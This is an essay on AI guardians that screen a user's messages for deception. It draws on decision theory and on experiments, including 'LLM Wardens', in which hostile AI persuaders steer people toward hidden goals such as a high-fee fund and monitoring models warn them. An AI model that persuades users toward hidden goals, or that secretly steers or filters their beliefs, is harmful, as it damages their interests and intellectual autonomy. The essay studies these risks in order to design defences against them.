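# AI Guardians That Filter Information, and the Intellectual Autonomy of Their Users

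## What would an AI guardian do to what a person sees?

An AI guardian is an AI system that works for one user and screens incoming messages, content and other AI systems for deception or pressure. When it finds either, it might attach a warning or hide the item. Spam filters have done a narrow version of this for decades, mostly by checking senders, links and telltale phrases. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make a broader version possible because they can process the argument in a message and discuss it with the user.

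People would want an AI guardian to protect them from other AI systems. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes current language models as already highly persuasive, and anyone with something to sell can use one to target people individually. A *hostile persuader* is an AI system that tries to move the user toward a hidden goal that the user would reject. A *benign adviser* helps the user honestly and has no hidden goal. The two are hard for a guardian to tell apart because they can send the same words.

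Suppose a retired woman keeps her savings in a deposit account, some government bonds and a few shares. The financial chatbot in her banking app tells her that inflation is eroding her deposits and that she should move everything into one fund, ideally this week. The chatbot's operator may earn a commission on the fund and have tuned the chatbot to sell it. Or perhaps nobody earns anything, the fund is a cheap one holding thousands of companies, and the advice is at least defensible. Her guardian can read the message and look things up, but it has no sure way to tell which is the case.

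### Six things a guardian can do with one message

The options below run from mild to severe, ordered by how much of the woman's ability to check for herself each one takes away.

The guardian can *ask her a question*. Before she taps the transfer button, it asks what she would live on if the fund lost a third of its value next year. She still has the whole message, and the guardian has added no claim for her to believe or doubt. But she cannot check how it chose the question, which already steers her toward caution. It might instead have asked what inflation will do to her if she doesn't move her money.

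*Annotation* leaves content visible and adds a warning, a source check or missing context. Beside the message's claim about past returns, she might find the fund's price history and a note about the commission. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes context cards next to doubtful claims, coloured highlights on misleading sentences with a short explanation and a source link, and warnings about speakers with poor track records. She can verify a note that links to evidence. She learns much less from a sentence without a note, because the guardian may have found no problem with it or may never have checked it. The second is quite likely because checking is expensive. Forethought estimates that thoroughly highlighting an hour's reading would take about three million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), which would cost at least a dollar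 at 2025 prices and possibly hundreds.

With a *rebuttal*, the guardian gives an argument against something the user has read or heard. Here it might argue that she will need this money within a few years, that a single fund can fall sharply, and that a person without a salary cannot easily wait for it to recover. She can now see both cases, but she cannot tell how hard the guardian looked for the best answer to its own rebuttal, or whether it would have argued just as fluently for the fund under different instructions.

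Up to this point, the chatbot's message reaches her intact. The same is true in *LLM Wardens* (2026), where a second model gives the user non-binding advice but doesn't block the first model's actions or rewrite the conversation.

*Summarising in place of the original* crosses the line. She reads that her bank's chatbot suggests moving her savings into one fund, followed by the words "high risk". She learns roughly what the message urged, but she doesn't see its reasons or the phrase "ideally this week", which might have made her suspicious without any help. If the fund is the cheap, broad one, the guardian has also settled a question that she would otherwise have had to think about. Marchal and colleagues point out that how current models weigh and condense conflicting sources remains largely opaque, so even a diligent user could not reconstruct why the guardian kept one thing and dropped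 another. A link to the original repairs much of the damage if the user clicks on it.

*Re-ranking* leaves the wording of a message unchanged but moves it, in this case below a letter from her pension provider and forty newsletters. She can still find it, but she would have to know to look for it, and she can't see the order in which things would otherwise have appeared. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) compares this general kind of influence with nudging, which means arranging options so that people drift toward one while all stay available. People remain free to believe what they like, but their surroundings make some beliefs harder to reach.

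Finally, the guardian can *remove* the message, so she can't read it or check what it said. That protects her from this attempt if the chatbot was a hostile persuader, but if it was a benign adviser, the removal is a *false alarm*, which is a warning or removal directed at honest content. She can see a mistaken warning and disagree with it, but a mistaken removal leaves her no trace unless the guardian keeps a log or a quarantine folder. *Screening* includes removing content, delaying it or lowering its rank before the user sees it.

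This ordering reflects how much the user loses the ability to check, not necessarily how much the guardian influences her. One well-chosen question when she is about to pay may affect her savings more than removing a hundred advertisements.

### Four meanings of intellectual autonomy

People who distrust guardians tend to appeal to *intellectual autonomy*, a person's standing and ability to form beliefs by judging reasons for themselves. The term covers several things that usually occur together, but a guardian can leave a person with some of them and not others.

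One is deciding for oneself what to believe and what to inquire into. Matheson and Lougheed, in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on epistemic autonomy, draw this from the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that autonomous people determine the course of their own lives. Any sensible version of this allows taking other people's word for things. Matheson and Lougheed cite John Hardwig, who held that anyone who never did so would end up with crude and untested beliefs. So the retired woman can decide for herself to rely on a guardian.

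Autonomy also involves responding to reasons. Sandy Goldberg, whom Matheson and Lougheed quote, defines autonomous thinkers as people who judge on reasons that they possess, whose significance they appreciate and which they could state if asked. Tanesini similarly ties autonomy to having one's own reasons for one's beliefs and being answerable for them. The woman meets this standard if she leaves her money where it is because she has worked out what a bad year would do to her. Her money may be just as safe if she leaves it there because a message never arrived, but then she has no reason for leaving it.

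A guardian could also affect a person's skill at judging, including judging whom to trust. Matheson and Lougheed mention Nathan King's view of autonomy as a mean between servility, where people outsource their entire intellectual life, and isolation, where they ignore what others know. They also quote Thomas Scanlon, whose account of autonomy gives a usable test for guardians. He wrote that autonomous people may rely on another's judgment, but must be prepared to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and to weigh it against contrary evidence. A woman would have such reasons if she had watched her guardian catch two frauds and miss a third, but not if she had only ever seen a filtered inbox.

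The remaining sense concerns power. Cardiff University's *Socializing Intellectual Autonomy* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, describes a researcher whose government could halt or skew the research on a whim, with no serious route of appeal. Even if the government never does so, the researcher suffers *domination*, which means being subject to someone's power to interfere at will. A company that can rewrite a guardian's rules overnight has the same kind of power over the guardian's user.

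If the woman instructs her guardian to remove anything that urges her to move her savings, she has made that decision herself, perhaps for good reasons. But she then sees no arguments about her savings, sound or unsound, and gets no practice at weighing them. If the guardian's maker can change what counts as urging without telling her, the maker also controls what she sees. Suppose instead that her son has installed and locked a guardian that only asks questions. She still sees the reasons and may well exercise her judgment, but she did not choose this guardian and cannot switch it off.

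A person's intellectual autonomy can also suffer without a guardian. If the chatbot conceals a commission, she reasons from a false belief about who is advising her. Coeckelbergh counts deliberate manipulation among the ways AI can make it harder for people to form and revise their beliefs, even though they remain free to do so in principle. Some protection might therefore make her better able to respond to reasons but less self-directed, and it is not obvious how to weigh the gain against the loss.

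*Epistemic paternalism* means interfering with a person's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they believe or know. A standard example is a judge who keeps unduly prejudicial evidence from a jury to make the jurors more likely to reach the right verdict. A guardian is plainly being paternalistic in this sense when it withholds messages for the woman's own good under rules she has never seen, but hardly so when it follows a rule she wrote herself.

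### Who proposes guardians

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed such systems. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, suggests "attention guardians", language-model assistants that would choose what users see according to values they state in conversation. Today's platforms instead infer what people want from what they click on. Lazar wants the guardians to run outside the platforms' control, and he allows that they might be "modestly paternalistic", as long as they are open about it.

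Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research borrow Lazar's term for a filter against digital noise such as clickbait and irrelevant advertisements. They add an "epistemic backstop", an agent that guards against deception by flagging fallacies and factual errors in real time, both in political discourse and in general reading. They also propose an agent to help laypeople when they consult a lawyer, doctor or financial broker, which fits the retired woman almost exactly. It would translate the jargon, audit the advice for conflicts of interest and suggest probing questions, shifting some of the power in the conversation to the layperson.

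They also want such agents to support a user's reasoning without replacing it. Given a page of notes, the agent would ask what the user thinks of the structure before offering to write the essay. On request, it should explain how it reached a conclusion, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would change the conclusion. Such explanations are hard to provide, and Marchal and colleagues concede that the step-by-step reasoning current models display may be a rationalisation after the fact. If so, the woman could read a clear explanation of why her guardian flagged the fund without learning the actual reason.

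Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), presented as a rough research note, describes five tools called "angels-on-the-shoulder". A recommender would rank content by what users still think worthwhile days later. A briefing tool would summarise the considerations behind a decision in expandable sections, a tutor would build personal courses, and a coach would mostly listen and ask questions. The fifth tool, the "guardian angel", would constantly monitor the user's mail, chat, documents and phone, and step in when the user is about to do something risky or at odds with their stated values. Its response could range from doing nothing to showing a faint visual cue, asking a gentle question or giving an explicit warning with analysis, and users could let it alert a trusted third party. It would also watch for signs of tiredness or hurry.

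In the savings case, a guardian angel would probably act when the woman opens the transfer screen, some time after the chatbot's message has reached her. It might offer to postpone the payment or get a second opinion. It is built mainly to catch her own lapses and would intervene against a hostile persuader only at the last step. Forethought thinks no part of this is obviously infeasible, although the tool would need to be very reliable before people tolerated it. In the overview of the series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), Forethought says it hopes builders will take up the ideas.

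Both groups mostly respond to deception by flagging, questioning and warning rather than by removing content. They discuss filtering as a way to handle noise and recommendations. This division is harder to maintain than it looks, because the guardian has to classify each message before it can treat it. A message urging a pensioner to buy a fund looks a lot like an advertisement, and a guardian that classifies it as noise will hide it without the explanation that a suspected deception would get. Forethought does warn of "fallen angels", close relatives of its tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. Its answer to the charge of paternalism is weaker. It suggests that "catching silly mistakes" might be a better frame than enhancing human judgment, which could help with adoption but wouldn't change the tool.

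The powers that make a guardian useful also raise three worries. A guardian that writes the notes, rebuttals and summaries can *steer* its user's beliefs, and its owner can secretly arrange this. Lazar imagines a billionaire who buys an AI-companion company and has its bots nudge users toward his politics. A guardian that filters and ranks can *narrow* what its user sees. Marchal and colleagues fear that it could drop material it classes as too complex, distressing or irrelevant. And a user who leaves the checking to a guardian may grow *dependent* on it through *deskilling*, the loss of an ability because a tool has been exercising it instead. The guardian's interventions also need to be justified. The retired woman may never have agreed to her guardian's rules, just as she never agreed to a hidden commission. If the guardian hides or rewords a message she would have wanted to read, someone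 ought to be able to tell her why that was permissible.

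## Can withholding information help the person it is withheld from?

No one can justify hiding a message from the retired woman without showing that hiding it could do her some good. It could not help an ideal reasoner. In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), the statistician I. J. Good considered people who choose by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He proved that they never do worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before they choose.

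Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells. A bettor can estimate a horse's chances from its jockey's name alone, or from the name and much other evidence. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the better-informed estimate if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that acting on the better-informed one pays more. Ramsey had already proved much the same in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note written before his death in 1930 but not published for decades.

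### Why free evidence cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

Write *a* for an act such as investing or abstaining, *e* for a piece of evidence that might turn up, and *u(a)* for how well the act turns out. Good's inequality is then:

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[u(a) | e]  ≥  maxₐ E[u(a)]

The left side is the expected result for someone who looks first and then picks the best act given what she saw, averaged over everything she might see, and the right side is the expected result for someone who picks without looking.

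The proof starts with the act she would choose without looking. That act is still available whatever she sees, so the one she picks after looking must be at least as good by her updated beliefs. Her possible updated beliefs average out to her original ones, so the old choice is worth the same on average as before. Looking is therefore worth at least as much as not looking, and more if some of the evidence would change her mind. Ahmed and Salow summarize this in *Don't Look Now* as "the sum of the maxima exceeds the maximum of the sums".

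Ahmed and Salow also spell out what "free" requires. Looking must not take money or time, or make her miss an opportunity. It must not affect the events on which her success depends, and she must update her beliefs by the rules of probability and expect to do so. Even then, a particular tip may mislead her, because she gains only on average.

Good applied the result to evidence people already hold by treating that evidence as a record and each time they consult it as a new observation. A guardian's quarantine folder is such a record, and an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would read all of it.

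In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out how to compare two sources of evidence. One source ranks above another if the lower one is a blurred version of it, made by merging or scrambling the higher source's results without any further access to the truth. Whitmeyer (2023) explains in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* that an ideal reasoner does at least as well with the higher source, whatever the decision. A guardian that removes or condenses messages using only the messages themselves produces a blurred version of the inbox, so it cannot help an ideal reasoner with any decision. A guardian that looks things up may be able to help, because its choice to pass or hide a message may reflect facts that the message left out.

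Anyone who defends filtering must therefore show that real users, or the evidence that reaches them, fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Reading takes effort

Suppose the fund the chatbot recommends has a 30% chance of being good. Investing pays +100 if the fund is good and −100 if it is bad, and abstaining pays 0. Without further evidence the woman should abstain, since investing would lose her 40 on average. Now suppose there are five independent reports on the fund, each right 80% of the time.

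Of 100 such funds, 30 would be good and 70 bad. One honest report on each would favour 24 of the good funds and 14 of the bad ones. If she invests only in those 38, she gains 1,000, an average of 10 across all 100 funds. The average gain rises to about 16 with two honest reports on each fund, about 20 with three, about 23 with four and about 24 with all five. The fifth report adds only 1.5, so if reading each one takes effort she values at 2, she does better to stop at four.

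But she could stop at four without help. A guardian is useful here only if it can sort more efficiently than she can, which is plausible for forty newsletters but less so for five reports.

*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning adviser who decides what information to make available to someone who finds thinking effortful and may ignore any of it. If there are only two possibilities, such as a good fund and a bad one, the adviser should disclose everything, because all the information can do is distinguish the two. With three or more possibilities, withholding some information can lead to better decisions.

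In one example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam in which the answer to each question is "true", "false" or "uncertain". Partial disclosure works best when the effort of paying attention falls within a middle range. Near the low end of that range, the teacher should present some of the true or false answers as uncertain, while near the high end she should make some of the uncertain ones seem closer to true or false. The student then gives more attention to the distinctions that matter most for the score.

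The teacher in this model cares only about the score, not the student's effort. Withholding information only shrinks the student's options, so it cannot leave the student better off once effort is counted too. A guardian that followed this model might make the woman a better investor by getting her to think harder than she wanted to. But her choice about the fund has only two possibilities, so under this model the guardian has no reason to withhold honest reports from her.

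### Someone else picks the evidence

The guardian has a much better reason to withhold information when the persuader is hostile. Suppose the chatbot has all five reports on each fund, all of them genuine, and shows her one favourable report whenever there is one. Nearly all of the 30 good funds have a favourable report, but so do 47 of the 70 bad ones, because the chance that all five reports on a bad fund are unfavourable is only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If she takes the report at face value, her belief that the fund is good rises from 0.3 to 0.63, and she invests. Over the 100 funds she gains on 30 and loses on 47, an average of −17.

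| What she sees | When she invests | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the guardian removes the message | Never | 0 |
| One honest report | When it is favourable | +10 |
| One report picked by the persuader, taken at face value | Whenever any of the five is favourable | −17 |
| The same report, labelled "the best of five" | Never | 0 |
| All five reports | When at least three are favourable | +24 |

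Removing the message serves her better here than letting her take it at face value, but that doesn't yet show that the guardian may remove it without asking her. A label that tells her how the chatbot chose the report works just as well. She can then work out that only 30 of the 77 funds with such a report are good, so her belief that the fund is good rises to about 0.39, and she doesn't invest. But removal and the label also keep her out of every good fund. If the guardian supplies the four missing reports, she invests in about 28 good funds and 4 bad ones.

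Good's theorem doesn't rule out the −17 because she updates incorrectly. She has learned only that at least one of the five reports is favourable, but she reasons as if a report drawn at random had been favourable. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) develops a decision theory for people who take signals at face value in this way, and one of its examples involves no persuader.

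In that example, the state is left, middle or right, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A bet wins 1 in the middle state and loses 1 in the others, so someone with no further information declines it. A signal then rules out right when the state is left, left when it is right, and both when it is middle. Someone who understood how the signal works could identify the state every time. Someone who takes it at face value always concludes that middle is the most likely state, so she bets every time and loses 1/7 on average, which is worse than she would have done without the information.

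The table also applies only if the guardian has identified the chatbot as hostile. Suppose the guardian cannot tell whether a message comes from a persuader that chose it from five reports or a benign adviser passing on the only report it has. If the user takes messages at face value, removing both kinds leaves the user 17 better off when the sender is hostile and 10 worse off when the sender is honest. Removal then helps on average only if more than about 37% of senders are hostile.

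The last row depends on favourable assumptions. The guardian must have the four missing reports, the woman must be able to weigh the reports against each other, and the reports must be independent. If the chatbot's operator commissioned five reports and withheld four, the guardian may not be able to find them. Even the label works only if it gives the right number of reports. Had there been only two, the same favourable report would have left her with a probability of 0.53 that the fund was good, and she should have invested. With twenty to choose from, a persuader could find a favourable report for about 99% of bad funds. An accurate label would then return her to her starting probability of 0.30, while a user who took the report at face value would lose about 39.

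### Influence she cannot set aside

So far the woman has reasoned from her evidence, though she was wrong about how it reached her. A message can also influence her in ways that have little to do with evidence. The phrase "ideally this week" is no reason to think the fund is good, but it may hurry her into buying it.

Good's proof depends on the assumption that a person who receives information can still make the choice she would have made without it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines this condition for cautious people who work with a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst expected result. Free information cannot make them worse off by that standard if they may ignore it, but it can if they have to act on it. Someone who can't put an alarming message out of her mind is in much the same position as someone who has to act on it.

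Economists have studied a milder failure in which evidence moves people in the right direction but too far. In an example of Whitmeyer's, an act pays 20 in a good state and −30 in a bad one, so it is worth taking only if the probability of the good state is above 0.6. A weak signal should raise a person's belief in the good state from 0.5 to about 0.56, which is still too low to justify the act. If she overreacts and raises it to about 0.63, she takes the act and loses on average. Underreaction is much less dangerous, because it can make her miss an opportunity but cannot, on average, leave her worse off than if she had seen nothing.

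The gap between the harm from overreacting to information and the harm from underreacting widens when somebody sets out to exploit the error. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) proves that a malevolent party can make an overreacting person's expected loss arbitrarily large but cannot exploit an underreacting person at all. I think this is the best formal argument for a guardian that slows its user down, for instance by suggesting that she wait until the next day before making a payment.

 

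Slowing down has a drawback. Suppose the woman shifts her belief only half as far as she would if she took each message at face value. The persuader's report now brings her to about 0.47, and she abstains. She also abstains after a single honest report, which loses her the +10. With all five reports she would still gain nearly +22, because four favourable reports are enough to convince her even when she discounts each one. Blanket suspicion hurts her most when she has little honest evidence, so it matters whether real warnings produce blanket suspicion or a more selective kind.

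### What she can infer from an empty inbox

A removed message can still inform a user who knows the rule for removing it. Suppose a newsletter recommends funds more or less at random. Her guardian finds all five reports on each fund, passes the recommendation on if at least three are favourable, and otherwise tells her that it has removed a recommendation. She can invest whenever a recommendation gets through and earn the full +24 without reading any of the reports. After a removal notice, her estimate of the probability that the fund is good should fall from 0.3 to below 0.03.

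The filter doesn't lower her average result in this decision, but it would in others. If a bad fund lost her 300 instead of 100, she would want four favourable reports before investing, and the filter might let through a recommendation with only three. She would average about +16 with the filter and +21 with the reports. Blackwell's ordering compares sources of information across every decision she might face, and a guardian can rarely foresee them all.

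Without removal notices she learns far less. If the newsletter mentions a given fund in one week out of twenty, a week of silence lowers her belief only from 0.30 to 0.29, even though she knows the rule. If the rule is secret too, she can't tell whether to raise or lower her belief, since a guardian paid by a rival fund might be hiding the favourable messages. She may not think about the silence at all. Geanakoplos lists failing to notice when nothing happens as a common error, and contrasts people who make it with Sherlock Holmes, who drew a conclusion from a dog that did nothing in the night.

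Under some conditions, withholding information fails to hide it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) considers a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but cannot falsify them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman holds back. A salesman whose five reports are all favourable therefore shows them all, because the buyer would assume a hidden one was unfavourable. If only four are favourable, he shows those four, and the buyer correctly infers that the fifth is unfavourable. The same reasoning applies to every smaller number of favourable reports, down to none, so nothing relevant stays hidden. Sanford Grossman's 1981 work on warranties makes essentially the same argument.

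This makes the label more valuable than it appears in the table. The guardian may not need to fetch the missing reports if it can tell the woman that there are five reports and that the chatbot can show her any of them. If she counts every report she hasn't seen as unfavourable, the chatbot has to show her three favourable ones before she will invest, and she averages +24. The 0 in the table applies only if the chatbot keeps showing her one report after that has stopped persuading her to invest.

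Milgrom's result requires a buyer who can detect concealment. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few items, in which case the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. If the woman has patience for only one report, she will again see just the most favourable of the five.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that the argument can also fail when buyers don't know how much the seller knows. A seller who stays quiet may have bad news or no news, so sellers with bad news can pass as uninformed. When a guardian doesn't flag a message, its silence is ambiguous in the same way.

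A guardian could make its filtering much clearer to users by publishing its rule and a count of what it has checked and removed. But persuaders can read the rule too. If it lets through any fund with three favourable reports, a persuader can keep commissioning reports until three are favourable. Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that publishing the rule helps users in this case, because, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes, extra information can lower expected value in games where people's actions change the probabilities of the states.

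## Do warnings sharpen judgment or only make people suspicious?

Suppose the guardian warns the retired woman about her bank's chatbot and she leaves her savings alone. The warning may have helped her tell a sales pitch from honest advice, or it may have made her trust all financial advice less. Her money is safe either way this time, but if she has only become more suspicious, she will also turn down the next honest adviser. To find out which has happened, researchers have to test people on honest messages as well as dishonest ones.

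### Two ways to believe fewer falsehoods

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate sharper judgment from greater suspicion. Suppose every message leaves the woman with an impression of how trustworthy it is, and she believes the message if that impression scores above a cut-off, her *threshold*. Honest messages score higher on average than hostile ones, but the scores overlap a lot. Her *sensitivity* is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely scores spread around their average). Sensitivity measures *discernment*, the ability to tell true or honest content from false or manipulative content, as opposed to trusting everything less.

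If her impressions follow bell curves, the numbers might look like this:

| | Honest messages she believes | Hostile messages she believes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (sensitivity 1, threshold halfway between the averages) | 69% | 31% |
| More suspicious (same sensitivity, threshold half a standard deviation higher) | 50% | 16% |
| More discerning (sensitivity 2, threshold halfway between the averages) | 84% | 16% |

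She can get to the second row just by resolving to be more careful. To get to the third, she has to learn something or get help from someone who knows more than she does. Yet a test that used only hostile messages would show the same improvement in both rows, from 31% to 16%. This has been a problem in misinformation research. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) points to experimenters who collected people's ratings of true news and then left them out of the main analysis or didn't report them at all.

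### The warden experiment

In *LLM Wardens*, 120 people recruited online, with an average age of about 30, each talked through four decisions, each with a different AI system. They chose between two job candidates, picked one of three simulated funds, decided whether to pitch a bold or a safe strategy to a board, and decided how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant. For each person, two of the four AI systems, chosen at random, were hostile persuaders, and the other two were benign advisers. A hostile persuader might try to get the participant to hire the weaker candidate or buy the fund with the high broker's fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second language model that read the conversation and could send them a private note after each of the AI's messages. The researchers preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and methods before running it.

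Hostile persuaders got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was 45 percentage points for the fund, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch. For hiring it was 19, too small in a study of this size to rule out chance. The warden was an off-the-shelf model, weaker than the persuader it monitored.

The warden also got in the way of honest advice. With a benign adviser, people who had a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often on average. In hiring, the warden too often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. When one benign adviser raised doubts about a candidate the participant had just favoured, the warden described this as "aiming to unseat your decision", though a good colleague might well have raised the same doubts. In the fund decision, the warden treated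 benign advisers' interest in the best average return as possible manipulation, and it reinforced some participants' existing worries about the worst case. A guardian with that habit would push the retired woman towards caution whether the fund was good or bad.

The other two decisions make the 8.6 points look a little less damaging. Participants who grew wary of the benign coding assistant typically still offered to help it by uploading particular files or pasting in the relevant text. This counted as a failure for the adviser but was arguably sensible. In the board pitch, people with a warden chose the better strategy more often even when their adviser was benign.

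A rough calculation, treating going along with the AI as believing it and again assuming bell curves, suggests that the warden did not work by making people more suspicious alone. If sensitivity had stayed the same, the fall from 65.4% to 30.4% would mean that people had raised their threshold for believing the AI by about 0.9 standard deviations. The same rise would cut a benign adviser's success rate from 90% to about 65%, or from 95% to about 77%. Either loss is much larger than 8.6 points.

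I wouldn't rely heavily on this calculation, because it combines four quite different decisions and the 8.6 is uncertain. If the groups with and without a warden were about equal in size, each had about 120 conversations with benign advisers, so chance alone could move the figure by roughly ten points in either direction.

The gain in discernment is also a joint result of the participant and the warden. A participant who did whatever the warden suggested would have shown a gain too, as long as the warden could tell hostile conversations from benign ones better than chance. Participants kept their wardens for all four decisions, so the results can't show whether they learned anything they could use alone.

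On a five-point scale, participants rated the warden 3.9 for trust, 4.0 for being understandable and predictable, and 3.8 for reliability and competence. But they filled in the survey before the researchers explained the study's design, so they rated its reliability without having learned which of its warnings were false alarms. By Scanlon's test, which requires people to have independent reasons for relying on someone's judgment, their trust was premature even if the warden deserved it.

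### Advice, alarm or mere presence

The researchers say they don't know why the warden influenced people. Its notes may have contained good advice, or any alert, regardless of its content, may have made people stop and think. People may also have been on their guard simply because they knew something was monitoring the conversation. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it only compared people who had a full warden with people who had none. No group had a warden that always stayed silent or one that could only sound an alarm.

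The answer matters for intellectual autonomy because if an alarm alone can sway a user, a guardian could sway her just as well with unfounded alarms. If it takes the explanatory notes to sway her, she is responding to reasons, or at least has some in front of her.

The researchers ran simulations in which language models also played the people being persuaded. They compared ordinary wardens with wardens that could send only a fixed notice of risk. Hostile persuaders succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its warning and recommend what to do. In a separate comparison, the researchers gave the simulated users no warden but told them to be vigilant and check claims critically. This instruction worked fairly well, though several wardens worked better.

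Both results favour the explanation that the content of the advice matters, at least for language models. Simulated users may be a poor guide to real ones, though. Against hostile persuaders, simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, and a target that obeys every instruction will do better with detailed instructions. No single model predicted human decisions well, because each made much the same choice on every run.

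The main simulation covered 14 scenarios, including voting, upselling and access to classified files. Wardens reduced hostile success from 34.7% to 12.3%, a drop of 22.3 points before rounding, but they also reduced the success of benign advisers by 14.8 points. In the statistical model that the researchers fitted to these runs, benign success fell from 93.0% to 82.3% and hostile success from 32.2% to 7.4%. On the bell-curve assumption, these estimates imply that sensitivity rose from about 1.9 to 2.4 and that the threshold moved about 0.8 standard deviations towards disbelief. The simulated users became both more discerning and more suspicious, and the increase in suspicion was larger.

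In simulations, hostile persuaders succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the user, and 10.8% of the time against one as capable as the persuader. Most of the protection came from having any warden at all, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that persuaders will become more capable than guardians. This may be because noticing pressure in someone else's conversation is easier than applying it successfully, but the simulations don't establish the reason.

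### How often must advisers be hostile?

The researchers made half the conversations in the warden experiment hostile. Outside a laboratory, the woman will presumably meet many more honest advisers than hostile persuaders. Whether a warden helps her on balance depends on how many of each she meets, as is also true of removing messages.

Let *h* be the share of her conversations that are hostile, and let *k* be how much worse it is to give a hostile persuader what it wants than to make a wrong decision with a benign adviser. The warden breaks even when

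h × 35.0 × k = (1 − h) × 8.6, so h = 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0k).

The break-even shares below are arithmetic from the published results. The researchers did not calculate them.

| Results used | Both mistakes equally costly | A hostile success ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| User study (35.0 points gained, 8.6 lost) | about 20% | about 2.4% |
| Simulation (22.3 points gained, 14.8 lost) | about 40% | about 6.2% |

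Equal stakes are realistic for some decisions. Hiring the weaker candidate is the same mistake whether a hostile persuader talked someone into it or a warden talked them out of honest advice. With file access the stakes are very different, since wrongly granting it exposes everything in a person's home directory, while wrongly refusing it means spending a few minutes uploading files. The retired woman's stakes are somewhere in between if the worst outcome is a mediocre fund, but if the "fund" is a fraud that takes all her savings, even ten is probably too low.

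Because of sampling error, the user study can't rule out that wardens spoil 18 honest decisions in a hundred rather than 8.6. At that rate, the break-even share at equal stakes would be about 34% instead of 20%.

This makes it hard to justify leaving a warden of this quality on all the time. Suppose the woman has 1,000 conversations that end in a decision, and 1% of them are hostile. The warden prevents 3 or 4 bad decisions in the 10 hostile conversations and causes about 85 in the 990 honest ones. It does more good than harm only if a bad decision in a hostile conversation is at least 24 times as harmful as one in an honest conversation. If only one conversation in 1,000 is hostile, that threshold rises to about 245 times. These estimates assume that she would keep reacting to warnings as the participants did in a single session, which seems unlikely. After the first few dozen false alarms,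 she might start ignoring the warden, which would then do less harm but also offer little protection.

A user would have some reason to ignore a high-risk warning. In the simulations, wardens sent somewhat more than twice as many of these warnings when the other party was hostile as when it was benign. A warning that is twice as likely in a hostile conversation doubles the odds that the conversation is hostile. That is useful if half of conversations are hostile, because the probability rises from 50% to 67%, but if only 1% are hostile, it rises to only about 2%.

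The obvious response is to use the warden less often. If it is used only when she is about to move a large sum or open her files to a stranger, it should help more, because the share of hostile conversations is probably higher and a hostile success does more harm. A better warden would also help, and the researchers plan to develop dedicated ones through improved instructions or further training. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations are hostile, the stakes are equal, and the warden still prevents 35 hostile successes per 100 hostile conversations. To be worth having, it could spoil the decision in no more than about 1 honest conversation in 280, roughly one twenty-fourth of the rate in the experiment.

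### Warnings about everything

No other experiment considered here tests a personal guardian against a hostile AI. But psychologists who have spent years trying to protect people from false news have run into the same difficulty.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most participants saw two mock Facebook posts containing a fact-check, tips for spotting bad news reporting, or news coverage of misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

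In the United States, a fact-check that emphasised who had made a false claim reduced belief in false claims by 0.35 points on the rating scale and belief in true claims by 0.11. A fact-check that focused on the claim itself reduced belief in false claims by 0.37 and had no clear effect on true ones. In Poland, however, the fact-check about the claim was the one that made people doubt true statements, so the American result may not be a reliable guide for designing a guardian's notes. Only the two kinds of fact-check improved discernment, and only in the United States. One kind of news coverage made it worse in Poland. In Hong Kong the effects were mostly too small to distinguish from zero.

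Hoes and colleagues worry that even a small rise in general scepticism could outweigh the benefits, because people come across far more reliable news than misinformation. On a rough break-even calculation, if doubting a true claim is as bad as believing a false one to the same degree, the American fact-check about the source does more good than harm only where at least 23% of claims are false. For the Polish fact-check about the claim, with a fall of 0.29 for false claims and 0.16 for true ones, the share is about 35%. These figures are close to the warden's despite the very different methods, though I suspect that this is partly coincidence.

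In the American sample, the only one the researchers followed up, all the effects had disappeared a week later. So a single fact-check is unlikely to make people permanently more cynical or better informed. But a guardian would be there every day, and a one-time experiment can't show whether its effects would fade or build up.

Researchers have argued more fiercely about *inoculation*, which exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation so that they will recognise manipulation later. In *Bad News*, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player acts as a fake-news producer trying to win followers with tricks such as emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. Players usually rate fake news as less reliable afterwards, but researchers disagree about how the game affects their belief in true news.

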